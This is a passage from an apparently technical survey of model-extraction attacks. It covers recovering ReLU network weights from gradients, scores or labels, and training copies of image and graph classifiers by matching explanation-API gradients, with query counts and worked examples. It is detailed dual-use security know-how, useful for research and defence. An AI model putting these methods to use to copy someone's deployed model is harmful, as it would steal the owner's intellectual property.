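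The proof is more cautious than it needs to be, however. Once v is fixed, the gap t_i − t_j is a weighted sum of the normally distributed entries of u, so it is normally distributed itself, with mean zero. The probability that such a number lies within ε of zero is at most proportional to ε, which for small ε is far less than ε^(2/3). Averaging over v gives

P(|t_i − t_j| ≤ ε) ≤ ε/(2√(1 − ρ²)), where ρ = A_i·A_j

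With the same h, c and δ, this allows an ε of about 9 × 10⁻⁷ and reduces the search to about 35 halvings per unit, which double precision handles easily.

Most changes lie much further apart than the closest pair. With 100 units, neighbouring changes near the middle of the line are typically about 0.03 apart, and about 20 halvings are enough to separate them. To stop early, the attacker needs to know when an interval contains only one change. Jagielski and colleagues check this in their own attack, which uses only scores, by extending the straight pieces at the two ends of the interval until they meet and querying the target at that point. If the score matches the height of the meeting point, the interval almost certainly contains only one change, and it lies exactly there.

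An attacker who knows h can tell that a search has failed if it finds fewer than h changes, and can then try again along a new line, so δ does not have to be very small. An attacker who does not know h can keep searching until the gradient at the last change found equals the gradient at the right end of the range. This stopping rule does not reveal whether two changes have merged or some lie out of range, so the attacker should also compare the copy with the target at some new points. Hiding the number of hidden units is therefore a weak defence. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) credits Daniely and Granot with showing that an attacker can recover a two-layer network exactly without knowing its architecture.

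Many real services return a probability instead of the raw sum. If the target passes its output through a sigmoid, the gradient varies within a cell, but dividing it by p(1 − p), as for a logistic model, makes it constant again. Real services also round their answers, so the attacker has to treat two gradients as equal if they differ by less than the rounding error, and will miss any unit whose contribution is smaller than that.

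### Why at least h gradients are necessary

The attack's O(h log(h/δ)) queries cannot be reduced much, because recovery needs at least about h gradient queries by the parameter count that Milli and colleagues use.

Counting numbers is only a heuristic, but we can prove that fewer than h gradient queries are never enough. Each gradient is the sum of the contributions of the units that are on at the queried point. With fewer than h queries, the attacker has fewer equations than unknown contributions, so there are numbers k₁, …, k_h, not all zero, such that the k_i of the units that are on add up to zero at every queried point. If we add k_i r to the contribution of each unit i, for any small nonzero vector r, the additions cancel at every queried point and the gradients stay the same. The scores also stay the same, since each score is the gradient multiplied by the input. But the network is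 now a different function, and the attacker cannot rule it out.

In the example, one query at (1, 1) returns (1.4, −0.8). The contributions (2, 0) and (−0.6, −0.8) add up to this, but so do (2.1, 0) and (−0.7, −0.8).

For 100 hidden units, the minimum is 100 gradient queries, and the proven attack uses about 5,200. It uses the extra queries to search for changes in the gradient. An attacker who already knew one point in each of 100 suitable cells could write down enough equations to solve for the contributions directly.

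### Replacing gradients with scores

The same attack works without an explanation API. The attacker replaces each gradient query with d + 1 score queries, changing one feature at a time by a small step s. In a ReLU network, the resulting gradient estimate is exact if all d + 1 points lie in the same cell. Milli and colleagues show that a small enough step makes this very likely for every gradient in the search, so exact recovery takes O(dh log(h/δ)) score queries.

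The guarantee, which holds only in exact arithmetic, requires a step of at most δε/(2(2 − δ)lh). (The printed theorem has ε in place of h in the denominator, but the proof uses h.) For the network with 100 hidden units and ε = 4 × 10⁻¹², the step would be about 8 × 10⁻²¹. In double precision, adding this step to a feature value of 1 leaves the value unchanged, so every estimated derivative would be zero.

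This version also wastes queries, because it estimates all d derivatives at every halving. With 784 features and 100 hidden units, it needs 5,200 × 785 scores, or about 4.1 million. The attacker can find a change by comparing slopes along the line, which takes only two scores per slope, and needs the full gradient only on the two sides of each change. Daniely and Granot's attack works this way, and their bound adds the number of search queries to dh instead of multiplying the two. For the same network, the search would need about 10,000 scores and the gradients about 157,000.

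Milli and colleagues estimate that using gradients reduces the number of queries by a factor of about d, here 784. This is the ratio between the two minimum query counts, and roughly the ratio between the two versions of their own attack. Compared with the more efficient score attack, however, the 5,200 gradient queries are a reduction by a factor of only about 32. A better search would widen the gap, because halvings account for nearly all the gradient queries but only a small share of the score queries.

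Oksuz and colleagues also call the minimum of about dh queries a number of "label queries", but this minimum applies to queries that return scores and is of little use for estimating how many labels an attacker would need. Milli and colleagues make the two easy to confuse because their abstract contrasts gradients with "labels".

Jagielski and colleagues published an attack that recovers two-layer networks with biases from scores. According to them, nobody had implemented the gradient attack at that point. They tested their attack on networks trained on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. For the smaller MNIST networks, the copy and the target agreed on all 10,000 test images. For the larger ones, they disagreed on two. Recovering the smallest network, which had 16 hidden units, took roughly 140,000 score queries. For a network with 16 hidden units, the formulas above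 give about 670 gradient queries when c = 0.1 and δ = 0.01.

The errors in the larger copies came from the estimated derivatives, about one in 10,000 of which was clearly wrong. A single wrong weight would do little damage by itself, but the attack uses the weights to calculate the unit's bias, and a wrong bias changes the unit's output on every input that activates it. The attacker would not have this problem if the service returned exact gradients.

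## Deeper networks: what attacks without gradients now need

The extraction risk that an explanation API adds depends on how well attacks work without one, and those attacks have improved quickly. Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, knew of no earlier attack that had recovered even the first layer of a network with two hidden layers. By 2026, researchers had recovered trained networks with six hidden layers from labels alone.

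### Recovering one layer at a time

Like the two-layer attack, all of these attacks look for places where a hidden unit switches and read its weights from the change in slope. Take a network with two features, two units in the first hidden layer and one in the second:

p = max(x₁, 0)
q = max(x₂, 0)
r = max(p + 2q − 4, 0)
f(x) = 3r

Units p and q switch along the straight lines x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0. Unit r switches where p + 2q = 4. Where p and q are both on, this border is the line x₁ + 2x₂ = 4. It becomes the horizontal line x₂ = 2 to the left of x₁ = 0, where p is zero, and the vertical line x₁ = 4 below x₂ = 0, where q is zero. Rolnick and Körding proved that in almost all networks a unit's border bends exactly where it crosses the border of a unit in an earlier layer, so a border that never bends belongs to the first layer.

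*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) recovers a unit's weights from second differences. At a point on the unit's border, the attacker takes a small step s forwards and backwards along one feature, adds the two scores, subtracts twice the score at the point and divides by s. The contributions of units that don't switch cancel out. At (2, 1), which lies on r's border, a step of 0.1 along x₁ gives (0.3 + 0 − 0)/0.1 = 3, and the same step along x₂ gives 6. Stepping along both features at once gives 9, the sum of the two, so the weights have the same sign; with opposite signs the result would be 3. The attacker now knows that r's weights are proportional to (1, 2) but still has to determine their overall sign, as in a two-layer network.

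Once the attacker has the first layer's weights and signs, they can compute p and q for any input and treat them as the inputs to the rest of the network. Researchers call this peeling off a layer. The attacker has less control over these inputs than over the first layer's, since p and q can never be negative. They also can't measure the weight on a unit at points where that unit is off. At (−1, 2), for example, p is off, so the second difference along x₁ is zero and the attacker can measure only the weight on q. To recover all of r's weights, the attacker has to find, for each unit of the previous layer, a point on r's border where that unit is on.

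### Attacks that use scores

Rolnick and Körding showed in theory that this approach can recover a network of any depth. In practice, they recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four hidden layers, but they recovered the second layer only in networks with two. Jagielski and colleagues focused on networks with a single hidden layer and lost precision on the larger ones, as described in the previous section.

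Carlini and colleagues improved on both. For a network with ten features and two hidden layers of ten units, they needed about 66,000 score queries, against 4.2 million for Rolnick and Körding's method. When they widened the hidden layers to 20 units, the older method did not succeed in ten attempts, and theirs took about 140,000 queries. Their largest network with more than one hidden layer had 80 features, hidden layers of 40 and 20 units, and 4,020 weights. Recovering it took about 370,000 queries.

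With one hidden layer, the new attack was more precise. For a network with 784 features and 128 hidden units, it used about 3 million queries, more than twice as many as the attack by Jagielski and colleagues. But its largest error in any parameter was around 10⁻⁹, compared with about 0.3 for the earlier attack. By the formulas in the previous section, with c = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the gradient attack on a single layer of 128 units would take about 6,900 queries.

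The 2020 attack needed only a polynomial number of queries but took exponential time to guess the signs, according to *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026). A layer of 20 units has about a million possible combinations of signs, and a layer of 100 has about 10³⁰. At Eurocrypt 2024, Canales-Martínez and colleagues presented a method that avoids this exponential search. It starts at a point on a unit's border and makes a small move to either side. The output usually changes more on the side where the unit is on, because there the ReLU passes the change in the unit's sum on to later layers, while on the other side it blocks the change.

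These attacks assumed that the attacker knows the number of layers and the number of units in each. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* removes this assumption for networks of any depth by letting the attacker guess a layer's width and check the guess against the next layer. If the attacker guesses three units too many, the weight vectors recovered for the next layer end in three zeros.

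### Attacks that use only labels

A service that returns only the predicted class still reveals where the prediction changes. This decision boundary is the set of inputs where the top two classes have equal scores. It consists of flat pieces and can bend only where a hidden unit switches. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues built an attack on these bends and presented it at Eurocrypt 2025. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, set out its steps:

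1. Find a point on the decision boundary by binary search between two inputs with different labels.
2. Move along the boundary in a straight line until the labels show that the path has left it. The boundary bends there.
3. Measure the boundary's direction on each side of the bend by finding how far each feature has to move to reach the boundary again. With 784 features, this takes 784 binary searches per side.
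4. Collect many bends and group those that come from the same unit. Two or more bends in different directions fix the unit's border, and with it the weights up to scale and sign.
5. Settle the sign, peel off the layer and continue with the next.

To determine a unit's sign, the attacker moves along the boundary in both directions from a bend and measures the distance to the next bend caused by a later layer. The distance is usually, but not always, shorter on the side where the unit is on, so the attack takes a vote over 100 to 1,000 bends per unit.

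Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues argued that the number of queries and the running time grow only polynomially with the size of the network. Their argument assumes that the attacker can find bends for every unit with reasonable effort, which Ito and colleagues dispute for deep networks. Ito and colleagues trained networks with 20 layers and 256 units per hidden layer on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and fed them random inputs. In each layer they looked for the unit that was on most often and the unit that was off most often. How often these units switched fell exponentially with depth. They also collected a million bends and found that each unit's share was roughly proportional to the chance that two random inputs leave it in different states, so a unit that is on for all but one input in a billion will almost never produce a bend.

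An attacker can safely miss units that are always off, because they contribute nothing to later layers. A unit that is always on affects every later layer, so an attacker who misses it will get the next layer's weights wrong. When Ito and colleagues left out one such unit in the ninth layer, collecting more bends reduced the error in the tenth layer at first but then stopped helping.

They recover the missing unit from the layer after it. ReLU has no effect on a unit that never switches off, so the unit's output is a weighted sum of its inputs. If x₁ in the small network above were always positive, p would equal x₁ and r would be max(x₁ + 2q − 4, 0). The attacker could then read the weight on x₁ from r's border without seeing p switch. If several units in a layer are always on, the attacker recovers only combinations of their weights, but these are enough to reproduce the layer's effect.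 In a test on a layer where 13 of the 256 units were always on, the recovered combinations matched the true ones almost perfectly.

Whether extraction from labels takes polynomial time therefore depends partly on how closely the copy must match the original. The repaired copy can be exact if a unit is on for every possible input. If the unit switches off in some tiny region, the copy will be wrong there, and finding that region may take exponentially many queries. An attacker who only wants high fidelity on random inputs can ignore that region. The exponential decline was measured on one kind of 20-layer network, not proved for all deep networks.

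### What the label attack costs in practice

For trained networks, only part of the 2025 attack worked from labels. It computed the boundary's directions from the target's own parameters and read each unit's state from inside the network. The whole attack later ran from labels, but on an artificial network with 32 features and three hidden layers of 32 units. This network had perpendicular weight vectors, and its biases were adjusted so that every unit was on about half the time, which makes the signs much easier to recover.

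*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) replaces the walk with a calculation that needs no further queries. A unit's weights contribute to the boundary's direction on the side of a bend where the unit is on, so the direction lines up with or against those weights more strongly there than on the other side. Averaged over 50 bends, this difference usually reveals the sign. In a network with five hidden layers of 128 units, the method got 506 of 510 signs right in layers two to five. The walk got 337 right from the same bends, even with access to the target's internals.

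This method extracted four trained image classifiers from labels alone. The networks had 784 features and either four or six hidden layers of 16 units. The attack recovered every unit except those that were on for at most 1% of random inputs, and the copies agreed with their targets on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 random inputs.

| Attack | Features | Hidden layers | Weights | Answer | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
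| Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | 80 | 2 (40 and 20 units) | 4,020 | Score | 370,000 |
| Ito and colleagues, 2026 | 784 | 4 (16 units each) | 13,472 | Label | 5.3 billion |
| Ito and colleagues, 2026 | 784 | 6 (16 units each) | 13,984 | Label | 106 billion |

The score attack took about 90 queries per weight. The label attack took about 390,000 per weight on a network with four hidden layers and 7.5 million on one with six. Almost all of the label attack's queries went into collecting bends, each of which took roughly 265,000 queries. The deeper network has only 4% more weights, but it took more queries per weight because the attackers collected 400,000 bends for it instead of 20,000.

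Computing time has fallen faster than the number of queries. The 2025 attack groups bends by running a slow matrix calculation on each pair. Chen, Tang and colleagues instead estimate a weight direction from each bend and compare the estimates with a simple multiplication. For 2,000 bends, this cut the time from an estimated 847 hours to about a minute.

They also extended the label attack to convolutional networks with max pooling. A convolutional layer applies the same small grid of weights, called a kernel, at every position in an image, and max pooling keeps only the largest output in each small neighbourhood. Because all positions share the kernel, bends from different units help recover the same weights. The attack extracted both convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small classic image classifier, with about 2.1 billion labels. An earlier attack on the same layers needed about 164 million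 scores. This suggests that an attacker needs about 13 times as many labels as scores, a far smaller gap than the table suggests, though the two attacks also differ in method.

Hiding a convolutional network's architecture doesn't protect it much either. In *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) noticed that a recovered weight vector is zero outside the image patch that the unit reads. The patch size gives the kernel size, and the spacing between patches shows how far the kernel moves at each step. They recovered the architecture of every network they tested, both from scores and from labels, with only a few extra queries.

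### What a returned gradient would replace

Gradients would save the most queries when measuring slopes. With 784 features, computing the second differences at one border point takes at least 1,569 scores. Two gradient queries, one on each side of the border, give the same information. In the label attack, two such queries would replace the 1,568 binary searches at each bend.

An attacker with gradients could also skip the decision boundary. The gradient changes at any border where the unit affects the output, so the attacker can look for changes along any line through the input space, instead of only where a border meets the decision boundary.

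Recovering the signs in deeper layers would still take work. In the first layer of a network with 784 features and 128 units, the units' contributions to the gradient are usually linearly independent, so the attacker can tell which are present. The second layer's contributions reach the input only through the first-layer units that are on. If half of the 128 are on, the 128 possible contributions lie in a space of only 64 dimensions, and many combinations fit the same gradient. The statistical method of Ito and colleagues should also work with gradients, since gradients contain the same kind of sum as the boundary's directions, but it needs dozens of points per unit.

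A unit that never switches causes no change in the gradient either, so the attacker would still have to recover it from the next layer. Any error in one layer's weights also carries over into the next, even with exact gradients. Ito and colleagues leave open whether extraction is reliable under realistic noise.

Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, show that the deepest layers can be hard to recover even with more information than an explanation API would give. They gave their version of the label attack access to the target's gradients, the outputs of its hidden units and the true weights of earlier layers. In eight runs on their largest synthetic network, the attack recovered no units in the deepest hidden layer. When they replaced the ReLU with a leaky ReLU, which lets a small fraction of a negative sum through, it recovered between 51 and 57 units in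 that layer, although the leaky ReLU did not have this advantage in every network and layer.

They also found that a copy's predictions are weak evidence of what its weights are. When the attack could no longer use the target's weights to find the signs, it got more of them wrong, yet further training on the target's labels still produced copies with high agreement. Errors in the weights are therefore better evidence of recovery than agreement on labels. In the four networks that Ito and colleagues extracted, every recovered hidden unit's weight vector was within 10⁻⁵ of the true one, after scaling both to length 1.

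### How many gradients a deep network needs

Milli and colleagues left open whether their theorem extends to networks with two hidden layers, and whether kh gradient queries, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to recover a network with k layers of h units each.

Counting parameters suggests why kh queries is the natural target. Suppose h is no larger than the number of features d. Every gradient is a weighted sum of the first layer's h weight vectors, so all gradients lie in a space of at most h dimensions. Once the attacker knows that space, each further gradient supplies only h new numbers. About kh² parameters remain unknown: h² for the first layer's position within the space, and h² for each of the k − 1 sets of connections between hidden layers. Dividing by h gives about kh queries, or 300 for three hidden layers of 100 units. For one hidden layer, this gives h, the minimum proved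 in the previous section.

In *Span Recovery for Deep Neural Networks with Applications to Input Obfuscation*, Jayaram, Woodruff and Zhang (2020) proved that, under mild conditions on the weights, an attacker can recover at least half the dimensions of this space from O(h log h) gradients at random points, however many layers follow. They estimated the gradients from O(dh log h) scores, but an explanation API would supply them directly. In experiments on networks of realistic width, they usually found the whole space, including all 80 dimensions for a network whose first hidden layer had 80 units. An attacker who knows the space still doesn't know the weights, but can tell which changes to an input have no effect on the output. Jayaram and colleagues used this to make images of digits look like noise while the network still classified them with high confidence.

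Daniely and Granot have an exact polynomial-time algorithm for recovering three-layer networks (two hidden layers) from scores alone. It would also work on a service that returns gradients along with scores, so the question for that depth is how much the gradients can reduce the number of queries.

The two-layer proof does not directly extend to deeper networks, because its binary search relies on each unit adding the same vector to the gradient wherever it is on. In a deeper network, a first-layer unit's contribution also depends on which later units are on. Even if the gradients at two points are equal, a unit may have switched on or off somewhere between them, so the attacker can't safely skip that stretch.

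## Trained image classifiers: fitting a copy to the gradients

An attacker who doesn't need exact recovery can skip the search for hidden units. They can query the target on some images and train a network of their choice to give the same answers. Earlier attackers trained this copy on the target's outputs, and Milli and colleagues added the target's input gradients. This method, gradient matching, works on networks of any depth but doesn't guarantee anything about the copy's parameters.

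### What a gradient adds to training

Training adjusts the copy's parameters to make a number called the loss as small as possible. If g is the copy, the loss for a queried image x is

loss = ‖∇f(x) − ∇g(x)‖² + λ × output loss

The first term sums the squared differences between the two models' partial derivatives over all features. For the output loss, Milli and colleagues use the cross-entropy, a standard measure of how badly one list of probabilities matches another. The attacker chooses λ, which sets how much the outputs count relative to the gradients. The service supplies f(x) and ∇f(x), which stay fixed during training. The attacker owns the copy, so they can compute ∇g(x) and how it changes with each of the copy's parameters.

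The linear target f(x) = 3x₁ − 2x₂ shows why the first term helps so much. Suppose the attacker queries (2, 1), where the score is 4, and trains a copy v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ whose weights both start at zero. Training on the squared difference between the two scores can move the weights only in the direction of the input, (2, 1). Training stops at v = (1.6, 0.8), where the copy also returns 4 but its second weight has the wrong sign. Training on the gradient instead minimises (3 − v₁)² + (−2 − v₂)², which is zero only at the correct weights.

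A deep network has far more parameters than features, so one gradient can't determine them all, but it imposes d conditions on the copy where a single output imposes one. A copy that matches both the score and the gradient at an image will also be nearly right for every small change to that image. The attacker could get the same result from d + 1 score queries at neighbouring points, but would learn more about the target by using those queries on different images, which lie in different cells. For deep networks, the saving from gradients should therefore be smaller than a factor of d.

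In a ReLU network, a small change to a hidden unit's bias moves the border where the unit switches on or off, but it doesn't change the gradient at an image away from that border. So if the service differentiates the raw scores, the gradient term doesn't adjust the biases during training, and the copy has to learn them from the outputs.

### Savings on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Milli and colleagues trained their targets on 50,000 MNIST digits or 40,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. They set aside 10,000 other images, without labels, for the attacker's queries and measured the copy's accuracy on a further 10,000. For each data set, they trained three targets of increasing complexity. The largest were VGG11 and ResNet-18, image classifiers with 11 and 18 layers. Each copy had the same architecture as its target and learned either from outputs alone or from outputs and gradients.

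| Data | Target | Approximate saving in queries |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | One layer (softmax model) | 1,000-fold |
| MNIST | Two-layer ReLU network | 100-fold |
| MNIST | Small convolutional network | 100-fold |
| CIFAR-10 | Small convolutional network | At least 100-fold |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG11 and ResNet-18 | 10-fold, to reach 75% accuracy |

The copy of the MNIST convolutional network reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, about one image per digit. Without gradients it took 1,000 score queries. On CIFAR-10, the same type of network took 100 gradient queries or 10,000 score queries.

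Milli and colleagues conclude that the relative saving depends on the model's complexity, not the task's. Their results for the small convolutional network support this, since switching to a harder data set multiplied both query counts by ten and left the ratio unchanged. But they tested no other architecture on both data sets, and the ratios are rough because they give their counts in powers of ten. The drop in the saving from 100-fold to 10-fold for the larger networks is a bigger problem for an attacker, because those networks are closer to what a company would sell.

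The copy of the one-layer model was as accurate as its target after a single gradient query. One query can identify a ten-class model only if it returns the gradients of at least nine classes, so each gradient query probably returned at least 7,000 numbers for an MNIST image. A service that explains only the predicted class would return 784, and the reduction in queries would probably be smaller.

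### The wrong architecture and random inputs

A real attacker may not know the target's architecture, so Milli and colleagues tested copies whose architecture differed from the target's. Gradients still reduced the number of queries 100-fold when the copy was a two-layer network and the target was the one-layer model, but only 10-fold at first when the roles were reversed. The convolutional and two-layer networks showed the same pattern, with better results when the convolutional network was the copy.

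The gradients of the one-layer copy's raw scores are the same at every image, while the target's gradients change from cell to cell, so the copy can match only a compromise between the target's gradients, however many the attacker collects. An attacker who is unsure of the architecture should therefore choose a copy more complex than the target is likely to be.

This advice is harder to apply to large networks. When VGG11 copied ResNet-18, gradients reduced the number of queries needed about 10-fold, but when ResNet-18 copied VGG11, they helped very little. Milli and colleagues say it is unclear which of the two is more complex. Two networks can classify images about equally well and still respond differently to small changes in individual pixels, so a copy may have trouble reproducing another architecture's gradients. That might explain the result, but nobody has shown that it does.

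An attacker may also lack suitable images. Milli and colleagues replaced the real images with random noise, drawing every pixel from a normal distribution. After 10 gradient queries, the copy of the MNIST convolutional network was 84% accurate. A copy trained on outputs alone needed 10,000 queries to learn anything, and then reached 71%. On CIFAR-10, 10 gradient queries gave 50% accuracy, while 10,000 queries for outputs alone gave 11%, compared with 10% for random guessing.

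Gradients have a larger advantage here mainly because the score attack nearly stops working. The gradient attack also gets worse, since it reached 95% on MNIST with the same number of real images. A classifier may give nearly the same output for different noise images, which would make the outputs of little use for training the copy. The gradients remain useful because they still depend on the weights.

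### Data on which gradients did not help

Quan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022), in *On the amplification of security and privacy risks by post-hoc explanations*, tried the same method on MNIST, CIFAR-10, chest X-rays in four classes (including Covid-19 pneumonia), and readings from motion sensors worn by people during four kinds of activity. Their attacker knows the target's architecture and holds part of its training data, without the labels. They measured how many percentage points the copy's accuracy fell below the target's.

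On CIFAR-10, a copy trained on outputs alone needed 10,000 queries to come within 25 points of the target. Matching the gradients cut this by 84%, to about 1,600. This roughly 6-fold reduction is close to the 10-fold one that Milli and colleagues found for their larger networks. Explanations also helped on MNIST. On the X-rays, a copy trained on outputs alone stayed about 40 points behind the target, and matching the gradients made the copy worse. Matching them made little difference on the activity data.

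Quan and colleagues attribute this to the size of the explanations. For each data set, they averaged the squared entries of the explanations over 1,000 examples, separately for the gradient and for Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM marks important regions of the input using the network's last convolutional layer.

| Data | Mean square, gradient | Mean square, Grad-CAM | Effect of matching the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
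| CIFAR-10 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 84% fewer queries |
| MNIST | 0.075 | 0.072 | Better copies |
| Chest X-rays | 0.0022 | 0.047 | Worse copies |
| Activity | 0.0000000007 | 0.21 | Little or none |

In their account, the X-ray and activity models were overfitted, meaning they had fitted their training examples too closely. Such a model predicts with near-total confidence on familiar data, so a small change to the input hardly affects the output. This explanation makes sense if the service differentiates probabilities, which flatten out near 1. The attacker made the problem worse by querying the target model with the data it was trained on, where an overfitted model's confidence is highest.

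A small gradient can still be informative if the service returns enough digits, because the attacker can rescale it, just as they can divide a logistic model's gradient by p(1 − p). Quan and colleagues matched the explanations at their original scale and gave them at most the same weight as the outputs. A typical entry on the activity data was about 0.00003, so at that scale and weight, matching the explanations required little more than a copy that is flat around every example. Forcing a copy to be too flat could also be why the gradients did harm on the X-rays.

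The Grad-CAM results partly support their account. On the X-rays, the mean square of its values was about 20 times the gradient's, and with 2,000 queries it narrowed the copy's gap to the target from 42 points to 30. But on the activity data its mean square was 0.21, nearly three times that of any explanation on MNIST, and it improved the copy only marginally. Size alone therefore doesn't predict how much an explanation helps. Quan and colleagues describe the gains for model extraction as modest, at 5-fold to 10-fold on CIFAR-10 and MNIST and less on the other two data sets.

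### Attacks that invent their own images

Most copying attacks need images that resemble the target's training data. Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, measured how much this matters with a CIFAR-10 target that was 95.5% accurate. Using only the target's outputs, they trained copies on other collections of images:

- With CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other things, the copy reached 93.5%.
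- With SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it reached at most 66.6%.
- With MNIST, it reached at most 37.2%.

Their solution is to train a second network, called a generator, to invent the queries. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, which the attacker gives to both the target and the copy. The attacker trains the copy to match the target's output on that image, and trains the generator to produce images on which the two outputs differ, because the copy can learn most from those. The attacker alternates between the two until the query budget runs out.

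Truong and colleagues measure disagreement by adding up the absolute differences between the raw scores of the two models:

D(x) = |f₁(x) − g₁(x)| + … + |f_K(x) − g_K(x)|

Here f_k and g_k are the target's and the copy's raw scores for class k. The attacker recovers approximate raw scores from the returned probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is a more common measure but works less well, because its gradient shrinks as the copy approaches the target, and the generator stops learning.

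Training the copy requires only the target's outputs, because changing the copy's parameters doesn't affect those outputs. Training the generator requires more, because changing one of its parameters θ changes the image and therefore the outputs of both models. The chain rule separates the effect of θ on the image from the effect of the image on the outputs.

1. The effect of the image on the disagreement is

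   ∇D(x) = s₁(∇f₁(x) − ∇g₁(x)) + … + s_K(∇f_K(x) − ∇g_K(x))

   where s_k is 1 if the target's score for class k is higher than the copy's, and −1 if it is lower.

2. The effect of θ on the disagreement is the sum, over all the features x_j, of

   (∂D/∂x_j) × (∂x_j/∂θ)

The attacker has the copy and the generator, and can compute every quantity here except the target's input gradients ∇f_k(x), which an explanation API returns.

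In the earlier linear example, the target is 3x₁ − 2x₂. Here the copy is x₁ − 2x₂, and a generator turns a random number z into the input (θ₁z, θ₂z). If z = 0.5, θ₁ = 4 and θ₂ = 2, the input is (2, 1). The target returns 4 and the copy returns 0, so the disagreement is 4. Because the target's score is higher, the gradient of the disagreement is (3, −2) − (1, −2) = (2, 0). Multiplying by z gives (1, 0), so the generator should raise θ₁ and leave θ₂ alone. Changing θ₂ would not help because both models already give x₂ the same weight. Raising θ₁ to 4.1 moves the input to (2.05, 1) and increases the disagreement to 4.1.

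Truong and colleagues had no explanation API, so they estimated the missing gradient from scores. They changed the image slightly in a few random directions and measured the effect on the disagreement. A full estimate would take 3,073 queries per CIFAR-10 image, but they found that a much rougher one was good enough to train the generator. At 20 million queries, their copy was 0.92 times as accurate as its CIFAR-10 target.

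In *MEGEX* (2021), Miura, Shibahara and Yanai use the returned gradients instead of these estimates. This avoids the extra queries for each generated image and gives the generator an exact direction. If the service returns the gradient of every class, the generator learns as it would if the attacker had the target model on their own computer. A service that explains only the predicted class returns only one of the K target gradients in the formula.

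With a ResNet-34 as the target and a ResNet-18 as the copy, *MEGEX* reached 92.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 20 million queries. The paper's rerun of the attack by Truong and colleagues reached 80.6% with the same budget. Truong and colleagues had originally reported 88.1%, which reduces the advantage of gradients from 11.7 points to 4.2.

The weak rerun also affects estimates of how many queries gradients save. Oksuz and colleagues cite slightly different numbers for the same comparison. In their numbers, the attack with gradients needed 2.5 million queries to reach 81.13%, which the attack without gradients reached at 20 million. This would be an 8-fold saving, but a comparison at 88.1% would probably show a smaller one.

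On SVHN, gradients made no difference. Truong and colleagues had already copied an SVHN target to within 1% of its accuracy using 2 million score queries, which left little for gradients to improve. Even completely random images had given them a copy with over 84% accuracy, so random inputs do not always make a score attack fail, although they did in the CIFAR-10 experiment by Milli and colleagues. Miura, Shibahara and Yanai (2022), in a follow-up also titled *MEGEX*, conclude that harder data sets require more accurate gradients, which fits the SVHN result.

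Even with gradients, generating the images takes many queries. The total of 2.5 million is 50 times the number of images in the CIFAR-10 training set (50,000), which the attacker is trying to do without. An attacker who can find similar photographs has little reason to use a generator, since CIFAR-100 images and ordinary outputs were enough to reach 93.5%. The method makes more sense for targets trained on rare or confidential data.

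### Copying graph networks through rankings

Some explanations are much shorter than an input gradient and still help to train a copy. In *How Explanations Leak the Decision Logic*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2025) attacked graph neural networks that classify molecules. These networks treat each atom as a node and each bond as a link. They repeatedly update the numbers describing each atom using those of its neighbours, then combine all the atoms' numbers into a prediction. The explanation gives each atom one importance score.

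The attacker in this study knows neither the target's architecture nor its explanation method. Different methods produce scores on different scales, so matching the numbers directly could mislead the copy. Ma and colleagues match the ranking instead. For every pair of atoms, the loss penalises the copy if it ranks them in the opposite order to the target. If the target ranks atom i above atom j, and the copy gives them the scores e_i and e_j, the penalty is

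−ln(sigmoid(e_i − e_j))

This is close to zero when the copy scores atom i well above atom j, and grows steadily when the order is wrong.

They also use the explanations to create extra training examples without further queries. They delete some of the atoms that the target ranks as unimportant, or change their bonds, and assume the prediction stays the same. This assumption could fail for some molecules, since removing several unimportant atoms together may change the prediction. Dropping either component of the attack made the copies worse, especially dropping the ranking loss.

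On NCI109, a dataset of molecules, a copy trained only on predictions had a fidelity of 74.4%. Adding explanations from Graph-CAM, a method for graphs related to Grad-CAM, raised fidelity to 86.0%, while adding raw gradients raised it to only 78.5%. The 4.1-point gain from gradients is smaller than the baseline's standard deviation of 5 points, and the best attack without explanations reached 76.7%. However, the copy always computed its own explanations with Graph-CAM, which favours targets that use the same method. A copy that computed gradients might learn more from a target's gradients.

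Ma and colleagues also tested a version of Milli and colleagues' attack on four sets of molecules. Its fidelity was at most 1.4 points higher than that of training on predictions alone. This supports their argument that an attacker who doesn't know how the service computes its explanations shouldn't match the values directly. In the image experiments, the attacker knew that the explanation was a gradient and could compute the same quantity for the copy.

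The gains were less consistent on larger targets that had first been trained on other molecular data. On a set of molecules tested against HIV, the ranking attack produced a copy with an AUC of 66.0%, compared with 62.7% for the best rival attack and 78.9% for the target. (The AUC is the chance that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one.) The copy's fidelity was 95.5%, two points lower than another attack achieved. Fidelity is a poor guide here because most of the molecules belong to one class, so a copy can agree with the target by nearly always choosing that class.

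Explanations helped most when the attacker made few queries. Their advantage over training on predictions shrank but did not disappear as Ma and colleagues raised the share of the attacker's molecules that were queried from 10% to 50%.

### Larger images and newer models

MNIST and CIFAR-10 images have at most 3,072 features, while many classifiers take images with 150,528. The closest test at that scale is the attack in *Fully Exploiting Every Real Sample* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2024), which matches gradients but has to estimate them from scores. The attack divides each image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels and changes one colour channel of a whole patch at once, instead of one colour value at a time. With patches of 900 pixels, a 224 by 224 image has about 56 patches, and the attacker needs about 170 queries to estimate the average slope for every colour channel of every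 patch.

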